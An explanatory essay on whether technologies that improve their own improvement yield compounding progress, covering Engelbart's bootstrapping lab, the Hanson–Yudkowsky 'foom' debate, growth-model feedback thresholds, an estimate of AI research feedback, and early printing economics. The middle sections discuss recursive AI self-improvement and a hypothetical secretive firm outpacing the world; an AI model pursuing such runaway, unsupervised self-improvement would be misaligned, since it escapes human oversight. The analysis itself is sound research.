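# Do technologies that improve their own methods of improvement make compounding progress?

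## What it means to improve the method of improvement

Some technologies are used to make their own successors. Early printers could learn parts of their trade from printed manuals, machinists cut steel with steel tools, and engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on older chips. When people use a technology's output to improve that technology, they create a feedback loop. If better tools help people make better tools, improvement should build on itself and perhaps speed up. The evidence for whether it has done so comes from historical records of prices, machine performance and the number of people who worked on the improvements.

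A tool can increase output, help make a better tool of its own kind, or change how people find improvements. A blacksmith with a better hammer can make more horseshoes a day, but his next hammer won't necessarily be any better. If he uses the hammer to forge a harder, better-balanced hammer head, it has helped make a better hammer, which he can use to forge the one after it. If he then starts recording how he quenched each head and how many months it lasted, and trades these notes with a smith in the next town, the notes change how he finds improvements in hammers and in anything else he forges, though they are no use for shoeing a horse.

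In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, a talk to an IBM symposium, Douglas Engelbart (2003), the engineer who invented the computer mouse, used "A" for an organisation's main activity, "B" for the effort to get better at A, and "C" for the effort to get better at B. The horseshoes are A, the new hammer is B and the notes are C. He argued that money put into B brings diminishing returns, and that investing in C overcomes this because gains at C multiply the gains at B, which multiply the gains at A. He called the result "a kind of compound return on investment in innovation". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* uses the example of an aerospace firm, where building a plane is A, adopting a new way to track design issues is B, and changing how the firm tests and judges such adoptions is C. The Institute promises that attention to C will move an organisation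 from an incremental curve to an exponential one, but it offers this as management advice and gives no measurements to support it.

Engelbart's levels and the feedback loop are different ideas, though they overlap. A loop needs no C work, since the smith can forge hammers with hammers for forty years and never write anything down. Engelbart's word for a loop was *bootstrapping*, which he used rather strictly. Under the Doug Engelbart Institute's definition, a team that improves a manufacturing technique is not a candidate for bootstrapping, while a team that improves the tools of collaboration is, provided that it uses those tools itself and becomes more effective at its job. That rule excludes the smith and most of the history of metalworking, which the wider definition includes whether or not anybody's thinking improved.

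### Additive, compounding and accelerating progress

A long run of improvement can take three forms, though people tend to call them all exponential. Progress is *additive* if a technology gains the same absolute amount each year, so that the percentage rate falls. It is *compounding* if the percentage rate stays roughly constant, so that each year's absolute gain is larger than the last. It is *accelerating* if the percentage rate itself rises. The table follows three imaginary technologies that all start at 100 and reach 110 after a year.

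| Year | Additive: 10 more each year | Compounding: 10% more each year | Accelerating: 10%, then 12%, then 14% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 192 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 563 |
| Growth rate in year 10 | 5.3% | 10% | 28% |

After three years the columns stand at 130, 133 and 140, which are too close to tell apart with patchy old price data. After ten years the differences are obvious. A short record therefore shows very little, and it takes a longer record to show acceleration than to show growth.

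A second distinction, which the table cannot show, is whether progress depends on growing research effort, the people and money that go into improving a technology. Suppose two industries each improve their product by 10% a year for twenty years. One employs 100 researchers throughout. The other starts with 100 and enlarges its staff by 10% a year, ending with 673. A historian who had only the performance figures would call both cases compounding. But only the first industry is *self-sustaining*, meaning that it keeps up or raises its percentage rate of improvement without growth in outside inputs such as researchers. The second kept its rate steady by increasing its research effort, and by the end each of its researchers contributed about a seventh as much percentage improvement as at the start.

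In the second industry, then, the loop was not strong enough to sustain the growth by itself, though it may still have helped. Perhaps without ever-better tools the 673 would have achieved less than the first 100 did. Later, a simple growth equation will show how strong the loop would have to be.

A *learning curve* can look like a feedback loop without being one. It describes how unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of units a producer has ever made. If a workshop's costs fall by 20% per doubling and its thousandth hammer costs 100, the two-thousandth costs 80 and the four-thousandth 64. At a steady thousand hammers a year, those doublings come in years two, four and eight, so costs fall more and more slowly. If annual output instead grows by a constant percentage, the doublings come at regular intervals and costs fall at a constant percentage rate. This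 compounding progress may come from growing sales and more practised workers, without any tool having improved another.

The smith's notes raise a different difficulty. Every smith in the country can use them without leaving less for him, and it is hard to stop copies from spreading. Economists call a thing with both properties a *public good*, and the benefit to smiths who never paid for the trials a *spillover*. A smith who weighs the cost of careful trials against his own extra income will do fewer of them than would be worthwhile for all smiths together, which is the usual reason for expecting people to underfund shared knowledge. Engelbart made a similar point about C work, which he thought rival firms could share because it is "pre-competitive". His examples were the industry consortia that drew up common quality standards, and the fairly small sum that the US Department of Defense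 put into what became the Internet. If he was right, a single firm has the weakest reason to pay for the level of work with the most leverage.

### Engelbart's plan and his laboratory

Engelbart also tried out the idea. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California in 1957 and by 1959 had approval to pursue his own research. In the resulting report to the US Air Force's research office, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed to raise people's ability to deal with complex problems by redesigning everything they think with. He divided this into physical artifacts, language, methods of work, and the training people need to use the other three. Computers were to be the new artifact. In an example far from how anyone used a computer in 1962, a fictional architect designs a building at a three-foot screen, and a computer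 "clerk" checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road outside.

Engelbart's strategy was a feedback loop in which researchers would pursue the quickest gains first, then use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore wanted to start with computer programmers. He gave nine reasons, several of them practical: a programmer often works alone, for example, and a program can be tested by whether it works. The ninth was that the research itself needed a great deal of programming, so any success would speed it up. He called this the "Basic Regenerative Feature" of the plan. The researchers dealt with complex intellectual problems themselves, so they were among the people their aids were meant to help.

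Under his plan, a group of four to six people would develop aids for their own programming, and they would get good at whatever kind of programming their research required. He thought this first stage "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but he would divide the program once the stage had shown that the idea worked. One group would go on making tools for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", and another would turn the results into systems for the outside world.

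Engelbart expected large gains from this method, and saw no reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness should not compare with those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. He had earlier favoured measuring them through controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but by 1962 he preferred a quick, rough approach. He thought the group needed only to know that an improvement had occurred and to rank competing ones. If it was making progress, its members would notice that they wrote and repaired programs faster, and if nothing was obvious after a year or so, they should then turn to more scientific methods. That is a sensible way to run a small exploratory team, but it isn't designed to produce a yearly record of the team's productivity, which one would now want.

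The team followed the plan. *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967), a progress report from the laboratory, describes text-editing programs on a CDC 3100 computer, on-screen debugging, and plans for an SDS 940 computer shared by a set of display consoles. The staff produced the report with the experimental aids it describes. This work led to NLS, short for "oN-Line System", which, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, combined the mouse, windows, linked documents and software for group work. Engelbart later recalled that the team developed links between documents, more than two decades before the web, because it needed them to keep track of its own work.

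In December 1968 the team demonstrated the system at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco, an event later nicknamed "the mother of all demos" (Landau and Clegg, *The Engelbart Hypothesis*). About a thousand computer professionals saw a mouse, interactive text, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart also presented the method. In his summary, reproduced by the Doug Engelbart Institute, bootstrapping means that the team develops the experimental system for its own real-life use. The Institute says the laboratory produced more breakthroughs than perhaps any comparable one before or since, but it exists to promote Engelbart's ideas and gives no measure to support the claim. The list of inventions is still remarkable for a small group, though it doesn't show whether each invention made the next one come faster.

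### Why it did not run away

Forty years later, the laboratory became a test case in a debate about whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a series of their blog posts on the question, most of them from late 2008.

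Hanson wrote that one type of tool *aids* another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form a circle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it may improve quickly for a while. Hanson wrote that these "storms" of mutual improvement usually die out, and that no more than three in human history had an effect large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that picks a promising set of tools, improves them in secret, uses the improved versions to improve them further, and reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

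Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying to get ahead of the world this way, though Hanson noted that he never spoke of taking it over. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, knew in some detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years to build them. If tight loops between tools can let a small group pull far ahead of everyone else, his was as favourable a case as history offers.

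Engelbart's team did not achieve runaway progress. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) reports that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed. As far as Hanson could see, the team's tools had not made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He doubted that Engelbart had missed some vital idea, and thought that seeing modern software would have made little difference to the team. A useful tool takes a few large insights and then thousands of small ones, which accumulate in a large community of people who build and use tools. A team of a few dozen cannot supply that many small insights, however good its tools are.

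The argument is a strong one against any plan for running ahead in secret. As a measurement it is weaker. Nobody seems to have recorded how fast the team worked from year to year, so "not radically productive" is an inference from how things turned out, and the loss of funding muddies the inference. A laboratory can be getting steadily better at its work and still lose its sponsor. On the other hand, a process that depends on a sponsor's patience is not self-sustaining in any ordinary sense, and a team with a large and growing lead in useful software ought to have found someone willing to pay for it. (Yudkowsky remarks that Engelbart does not seem to have tried to become Bill Gates.)

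In his reply, Yudkowsky accepts that the laboratory did not achieve runaway improvement but gives a different reason: too little of the gain fed back into the part of the work that mattered. He borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A chain reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. His everyday example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine instructions. Compiling its own source code may make it 50% faster once, but the faster compiler is no better at finding further speed-ups.

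He thought Engelbart's tools were much more like the compiler than the uranium. Suppose Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing is dealing with the typewriter. Then cutting and pasting on a screen, which Engelbart expected to make a writer 20% more productive, delivers 2%. The rest of the labour is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in the writer's brain, and the software does not improve the brain. The same is true of inventing better software. Small returns also add up to little, however many rounds they go through. If each gain produces another a tenth its size, a gain of 20 points leads to 2 more, then 0.2, and the total never passes about 22.

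Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s equipment, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the boost didn't matter, because a one-time improvement of 50% is useful but doesn't start a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky also argued that a team gains little from better tools if most of the progress it relies on comes from outside. A team that makes 1% of that progress and buys in the rest can apply its private tools only to that 1%, so a 50% improvement in its methods becomes 0.5% overall. Engelbart needed chips, computers and electricity from outside. If his team had gained 50% from its tools, then a further 10% from the improved tools, then 1%, it would have ended up about two-thirds more productive, while the rest of the world had a thousand times as many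 brains. Hanson thought progress came from thousands of small insights, which is nearly the same point as Yudkowsky's about thousands of outside engineers. They disagreed about whether this would always be true. Yudkowsky held that the story would change if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual labour, whereas Hanson asked why anyone who didn't believe that of UberTool should believe it of a small team of AIs.

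The tenfold error in Yudkowsky's reply is a supposition he made for the sake of argument, and he admits to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. In that paper, Engelbart also wanted more than quicker typing. He called for new methods and training as well as screens, and he hoped for computers that would inspect the structure of an argument and point out its weak places. If that had worked, some of the gain would have reached the hard part of the job. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much of the work of improvement the tools could take over, and nobody knows this for the SRI laboratory.

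Another answer to Hanson is that the gains did arrive, but he looked for them in the wrong place. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He writes that computer mice did take over the world, though in "a broad slow cascade" that merged into ordinary economic growth. One can take the point further than he does. Later programmers worked on screens, with linked documents and shared files, and used them to write better software. Chip designers could not lay out a modern processor without the computers that earlier processors made possible. On this view, improvements did feed back into further improvement, but across a whole industry. The same spillovers that kept the laboratory from gaining a private lead carried its methods to far more people than it could have employed. Yudkowsky doubted that even this wider loop, in which computers are used to make computers, could hold *k* above one.

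The loop is harder to isolate in the industry than in the laboratory because the industry was also adding people and money. Computers helped improve computing, but so did the engineers who joined. Separating these effects requires several decades of data on both performance and research effort. If performance kept growing at the same percentage rate while effort stayed flat, that would be strong evidence for an industry-wide loop and against Yudkowsky's low *k* as an account of that industry. If the rate held up only as effort multiplied, that would suggest that the loop helped but could not sustain the growth by itself. If effort stayed flat and the gains came in a single step and then faded, the pattern would resemble that of the compiler.

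Testing Hanson's point about communities requires comparing workshops and firms that kept their improvements to themselves with those that shared them, to see which pulled ahead. For any of this to be relevant to feedback loops, someone also has to trace how a tool's output was used to make the next tool, and estimate how much of that work the tool did and how much people did. Engelbart's laboratory cannot supply such evidence, because it had one small team and no yearly figures, but trades with decades or centuries of recorded prices are more likely to.

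## When a feedback loop produces compounding gains

Yudkowsky's chain reaction grows only if each gain leads, on average, to more than one further gain. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that gives a similar threshold for technologies. In it, the improvement people make in a year depends on how much research they do and on how good the technology already is:

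yearly improvement = Eᵐ × Tⁿ

*E* is research effort and *T* is the level of the technology, such as the number of calculations a chip can perform each second. The power *m* describes the effect of extra effort. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much improvement in a year. If *m* is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The power *n* describes the feedback from past progress. If *n* is positive, better technology helps people make larger improvements. If *n* is negative, each gain is smaller than the last because the easy improvements have already been made. If *n* is zero, past progress doesn't affect the size of new gains, so progress is additive.

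Dividing the yearly improvement by *T* gives the percentage rate, which is Eᵐ × Tⁿ⁻¹. While effort stays constant, only Tⁿ⁻¹ can change. As the technology improves, this term shrinks if *n* is below 1, so progress slows. It stays the same if *n* is 1, so progress compounds, and it grows if *n* is above 1, so progress accelerates. The table shows three technologies that start out improving by 10% a year, with constant effort.

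| Power *n* | Rate at the start | Rate after a 32-fold improvement | Rate after a 1,024-fold improvement | Years to reach 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 150 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 69 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 38 |

A 1,024-fold improvement is ten doublings. With a power of 0.8, each doubling cuts the percentage rate of improvement by about 13%, so the rate falls to a quarter of its initial value after ten doublings. With a power of 1.2, each doubling raises the rate by about 15%, so it quadruples after ten.

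Progress in the top row does feed on itself, as people who used the technology might well think. Its yearly gain ends up 256 times as large in absolute terms as at the start. The loop helps a great deal, but it isn't strong enough to keep up the percentage rate. In the bottom row, the formula gives an infinite level after 50 years, so something must weaken the loop before then. Compounding at constant effort looks like a coincidence, because it needs a power of exactly 1. In practice, though, a power of 0.99 would be hard to tell apart from 1, since ten doublings of the level would lower the rate only from 10% to 9.3%.

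Jones was trying to explain why much more research had not brought faster economic growth. In many earlier models, including the Paul Romer model that Jones adapted, a larger research workforce permanently raises the growth rate, as in the equation when *n* is 1. But the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s without a matching rise in growth. If *n* is below 1, steady percentage growth requires research effort that keeps increasing, and long-run growth then depends partly on how fast the population grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that *n* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

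*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) explains the same puzzle differently. A larger market supports more kinds of product, and each kind may need its own research to keep improving. Young's example is contraceptives, which have grown in number and type. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product gets as much attention as before and improves no faster, even if *n* is 1. Economy-wide figures therefore can't show how strong the feedback is in one technology. Measuring that requires counting the effort that went into that technology alone.

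### How to add up a loop

The power *n* is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. When the technology gets 1% better, the yearly improvement gets *n*% larger. A single value of *n* may combine several ways a technology affects its own improvement.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in chips makes chip-design software 0.8% more effective, and that a 1% improvement in the software raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.5%. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues show that elasticities along a loop multiply in this way, while the strengths of parallel loops add. If engineers also learn from earlier designs, with a strength of 0.5, the two loops add up to 0.9. If the remaining improvements are harder to find, with an effect of −0.3, the total, *n*, is 0.6.

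The strengths of the links in a feedback loop multiply, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Engelbart's tools, which he thought sped up editing but hardly helped anyone invent.

Sales can create another feedback loop. Suppose that a 1% improvement in chips raises revenue by 1%, that chip makers spend a fixed share of revenue on research, and that *m* is 0.5. This raises the total by 0.5, to 1.1. Progress then accelerates, but only while there are more engineers to hire, so the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. Davidson and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition for networks of loops, including those where revenue pays for machines and data that build up over the years.

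The strength of a link can also change as tools take over more of the work, which was Yudkowsky's reason for treating AI differently from Engelbart's software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones derived conditions under which AI automation could make a whole economy's growth accelerate or even explode. Cunningham and colleagues treat this paper as the foundation of economic work on self-improving AI.

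### What a weak loop can do

Some loops return part of a gain without changing how fast people make discoveries. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, studied the goods that firms buy from one another and use up in production. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his example that bad roads reduce the output of the construction industry, which then builds fewer roads. Conversely, better roads make construction cheaper, so the industry can build more of them.

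If such a loop returns half of each gain, an initial gain of 10 brings another 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total levels off at 20, twice the initial gain. In general, a loop that returns a share *s* of each gain multiplies the initial gain by 1/(1−*s*). Jones puts the share of these goods in total output at about one half, so his multiplier is about 2.

When gains keep coming from outside the loop, the loop doubles each of them. Progress can then run twice as fast as it would without the loop for a century, and still fade soon after the outside gains stop.

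### The return to research

The same kind of multiplier affects how much progress an industry gets from a growing research staff. Suppose that a technology improves at a steady percentage rate while the effort behind it grows. In the expression Eᵐ × Tⁿ⁻¹, growing effort pushes the rate up by *m* times the growth of effort. If *n* is below 1, the improving technology pulls the rate down by (1−*n*) times its own growth. The rate is steady only if these cancel out:

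*m* × growth of effort = (1−*n*) × growth of the technology

The growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort therefore equals *m*/(1−*n*). This ratio is the *return to research*. If effort grows by 5% a year and the technology by 10%, the return is 2, and a doubling of effort goes with roughly a fourfold improvement in the long run.

Without feedback, *n* would be zero and the return would be *m*. The return is twice *m* when the power *n* is 0.5, and five times *m* when it is 0.8. A feedback loop can therefore be responsible for much of an industry's progress even if that progress would slow down without a growing number of researchers.

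The ratio is convenient because it can be calculated from only two growth rates, but it depends on several assumptions. The rate of improvement must have been steady for a long time, and *m* and *n* must not have changed. The gains must have come from the effort the historian counted, not from discoveries in another industry. That effort includes equipment as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, which is correct if firms spend their money where it is most effective. Another method is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending.

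Even a perfect measurement of the return wouldn't determine *m* and *n* separately. A return of 2 could mean that *m* is 1 and *n* is 0.5, or that *m* is 0.4 and *n* is 0.8. If hiring stopped, the rate would halve after a fourfold improvement with *n* at 0.5, but only after a 32-fold improvement with *n* at 0.8. And *n* reflects the help from better tools minus the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

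### Bottlenecks, ceilings and spurts

A feedback loop can be strong at first and weaken as it runs. Suppose a workshop needs 50 days to design a new tool and 50 days to test it, and better tools speed up the designing but not the testing. When design is twice as fast, the whole job takes 75 days. When design is ten times as fast, the job takes 55 days. Testing has then become the *bottleneck*, and because it still takes 50 days, better tools can never make the whole job twice as fast.

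The elasticity falls at the same time. At the start, designing takes half the total time, so making it 1% faster makes the whole job about 0.5% faster. After the tenfold gain, designing takes 5 days out of 55, and making it another 1% faster speeds up the whole job by only about 0.09%. If the other links in the loop multiply to 2.4, the loop's strength starts at 1.2, enough for design speed to accelerate. It drops below 1 once the design time is down to about 36 days, and is only about 0.2 after the tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress is fast on the part that tools can help with, then stalls unless the tools begin to help with the other part too.

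Jones uses the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to explain why one reform seldom makes a poor country rich. A multiplier spreads success from one industry to others, but if production needs electricity, roads and honest officials all at once, fixing only one of them achieves little.

Feedback may be strong in the supply of ideas and still not reach the finished product. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Ten varieties make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair produced a useful plant without further work, progress would accelerate dramatically. But someone has to grow and test the crosses, and in Weitzman's model, growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas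 into usable ones.

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, returned to the puzzle of how so many combinations could lead to ordinary exponential growth. Part of the answer is that very good combinations may be exponentially rare. Twenty ingredients, each of which a cook can use or leave out, make about a million recipes. If each extra point of quality makes a recipe half as common, the best will score roughly 20. Forty ingredients make about a trillion recipes, a million times as many, but the best will score roughly 40, only twice as high.

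A *ceiling* also stops a loop. A process that is already 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency, however good its tools become. Progress may become harder long before it reaches the limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains amplify later gains if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the paper's reference model, the rate at which progress gets harder doubles by halfway to the ceiling and is five times its starting value at 80% of the way. If the feedback stays constant, a ratio that starts at 2.5 would therefore fall to 1.25 at halfway, 1 at 60% and 0.5 at 80%. A scientific advance could raise the ceiling and start another spurt.

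*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the same pattern as an S-shaped curve. A new method develops slowly, brings rapid gains as people find uses for it, and then runs short of opportunities, until another method or a new way of organising the work takes over. A historical record that covers only the steep part of one curve will look like self-sustaining acceleration. A longer record makes this mistake less likely, but several overlapping curves can also look like steady compounding.

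### An estimate for AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then unquestionably follow. Under the growth equation, however, machines could do all the research on their successors and progress could still get slower and slower, if improvements became hard enough to find or if one necessary step stayed slow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated how strong the feedback loop in AI research is now.

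One model of AI progress has a feedback loop with three links. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Algorithms are measured by how little computing power developers need to train a system to a given standard, and capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a common scale. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

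The paper uses a value of 1 for the return to research, because it estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a capability point. Nobody has measured how much a capability point adds to research effort, but for gains to compound, it would have to add 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

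They then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers in a more recent Anthropic survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points comes to 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required about a tenfold gain.

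Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on the engineers' own reports. Research also needs more than labour, so the gain in research as a whole would be smaller. But 9% is an average over about two years of models, and they think each point has been adding more than the last, so the latest points could add much more than 9%.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so even the 9% estimate would be enough for acceleration. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing faster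 than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. There is also evidence that newer algorithms help most when developers train with very large amounts of computing power, so better algorithms might do less than the formula implies if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it is getting stronger. This is a reasonable best guess, though changing one input is enough to reverse it. They also distinguish the ability to improve algorithms from the wider abilities that matter to the economy. AI systems might improve faster and faster at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, including the design of some algorithms, but much more slowly at everything else.

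The speed of AI progress alone would not show whether gains amplify one another. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and more researchers speed up progress without affecting whether this amplification occurs, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold for it may amplify gains too slowly for anyone to notice. Sunehag proposes a test based on work instead of speed. Each system in a series must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. If a comparable improvement means the same percentage gain, ordinary compounding at constant effort fails this test, because each step takes as much work as the one before. Progress can also speed up while each step takes more work than the last, if enough people and machines are added.

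Burtsev also extends the threshold to groups, which bears on Hanson's argument that progress comes from large communities. Suppose two laboratories each score 0.7 from their own feedback, so gains in either would fade if it worked alone. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair scores 1.1 and gains grow as they pass back and forth. Burtsev has no measurements of how much real laboratories gain from one another, but he describes ordinary channels: watching competitors, exchanging scientific information, reusing software and recruiting from the same pool of workers.

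## Printing: cheaper books and the spread of technical knowledge

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Printed books could then help improve printing itself in two ways. They could teach printers to work faster or more cheaply. They could also teach merchants, millwrights and chemists to improve their own work, and some of those improvements might reach printers as better paper or better machines. The first effect should show up as cheaper books and faster presses, and the second as faster growth in the places that printed most.

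### Four kinds of work

A printed book took four kinds of work. A typefounder carved each letter on the end of a steel punch, hammered the punch into a piece of copper, and used the hollow as a mould to cast as many copies as the printer needed. A papermaker pulped rags in a water-driven mill and lifted the sheets from a vat one at a time. A compositor picked the metal letters out of a case and arranged them into lines and pages. Two pressmen then inked the type, laid a sheet on it, and pulled a bar to press the paper against the type.

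Printed instructions could have helped most with making type, because a newcomer had to know the right mixture of metals and the design of the mould. They could do less for presswork, which people learned by doing. Compositors had to be able to read, and cheap schoolbooks helped more people learn. Compositors could also set a new edition more easily from a printed copy than from a manuscript, because they could follow the printed copy line by line. Such reprinting was common. For example, at least fourteen publishers in nine cities published at least 35 editions of Erasmus's *Praise of Folly* between 1509 and 1520 (Queiró 2018, *Knowledge and Growth*).

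The gain from wider literacy was probably small. In *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie* ("The carpenter, the printer and the genesis of the European knowledge economy"), van Zanden (2005) found that almost from the start, printers' workmen earned hardly more than other skilled workers. Evidently, men who could do the work were easy to find. But he traces the low wages of skilled workers in western Europe to the century after the Black Death, before anyone could have learned from a printed schoolbook.

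Paper limited the first loop further, because it made up about half the cost of producing a book. Even if printers had learned from books how to do everything else for free, the price could only have halved unless paper also became cheaper. This is the same kind of bottleneck as the testing stage in the toolmaker's workshop. Van Zanden quotes a calculation from the end of the fifteenth century that setting and printing about a thousand copies of a book cost one three-hundredth as much as copying them by hand. Yet in 1470, according to another figure van Zanden quotes, a printed text was only 50 to 80% cheaper than a handwritten one. The cost of paper helps to explain the difference.

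### How fast books became cheaper

Little is known about book prices before the printing press. Clark (2004), in *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous*, collected book prices to measure the cost of living for well-off English people from 1209 to 1869. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, his figures for the years before 1450 rest on only 32 prices, for manuscripts of differing size and quality. Prices seem to drop around 1350, when paper may have been replacing parchment in England. Printing may therefore have continued an existing decline, but the data are too poor to tell.

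The evidence after 1450 is better. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports, using Clark's data, that the real price of books in England fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530, then settled at about a third of its old level until the late 1700s. In van Zanden's Dutch estimates, book prices fell by two-thirds by 1500, then took another three hundred years to halve.

The Dutch series is partly a simulation. Van Zanden filled the gaps between surviving prices by combining records of wages and paper prices with assumed savings from larger scale and from practice. Production costs estimated this way fell by 50 to 60% between 1475 and 1495, while reliable prices for actual books fell by about 70%. The price kept falling afterwards, but not as fast in any later century as in the fifty years after Gutenberg.

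A larger collection of prices suggests a longer decline. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600. In an article about it for the LSE's business blog, they report that the raw price of books fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years. Some of that fall came from changes in the books, such as fewer illustrations or ink colours. After adjusting for content and format, they put the fall at 1.7% a year. The table spreads each fall evenly over its period.

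| Place and period | Total fall in price | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1450–1530 | 75% | 1.7% |
| England, 1530 to the late 1700s | none | 0% |
| Netherlands, 1450–1500 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Netherlands, 1500–1800 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Europe, first century of printing, raw | 91% | 2.4% |
| Europe, first century of printing, adjusted | 82% | 1.7% |

The three records give different dates for the end of the fast decline in book prices. Dittmar and Seabold stress that the decline was sustained rather than a single drop, so on their figures printing made compounding progress for about a century. The English fall was over by 1530, and the Dutch one had slowed sharply by some point in the sixteenth century. Both national series show very little progress over the two centuries after 1600. The percentage rate of decline therefore fell, and there is no sign that it rose after the first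 few decades.

Even 1.7% a year was extraordinary at the time. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006) estimates that technology before 1800 typically advanced at well below 0.1% a year. AI Impacts cites another estimate, that productivity in book production rose twentyfold in the first two hundred years, or 1.5% a year. Productivity here means the wage of a person who produces copies divided by the price of a standard book. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the English prices. If a book fell to a third of its old price, a twentyfold gain would require real wages to have risen more than sixfold, which they did not. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but its concentration in the early period is much less so.

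By van Zanden's count, European printers published about 2,000 editions a year around 1500, at least 5,000 in 1600, over 10,000 in 1700 and about 20,000 in 1800. After an initial burst of about 20% a year, output grew by 0.7 to 0.9% a year for three centuries, which is close to compounding. But books hardly got cheaper for most of that time. Output grew because more people were buying books and more printers were using much the same equipment to supply them, so the growth is not evidence that printing was steadily improving itself.

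Book production was already growing before the press. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates that the combined output of manuscripts and printed books grew by about 1% a year on average over thirteen centuries. AI Impacts calculates from these estimates that production doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. If these figures are right, growth accelerated, but the manuscript estimates depend on a long series of corrections for lost books. The figures also measure how many books were produced, not how efficiently printing shops worked.

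### Paper, print runs and rivals

Most of the early fall in book prices did not depend on printers learning from books. Paper became much cheaper because papermakers improved their methods and built larger works, which van Zanden attributes to printers' rapidly growing demand. This was a feedback loop through sales, in which cheaper books sold in larger numbers, printers bought more paper, papermakers produced it more cheaply, and books became cheaper again.

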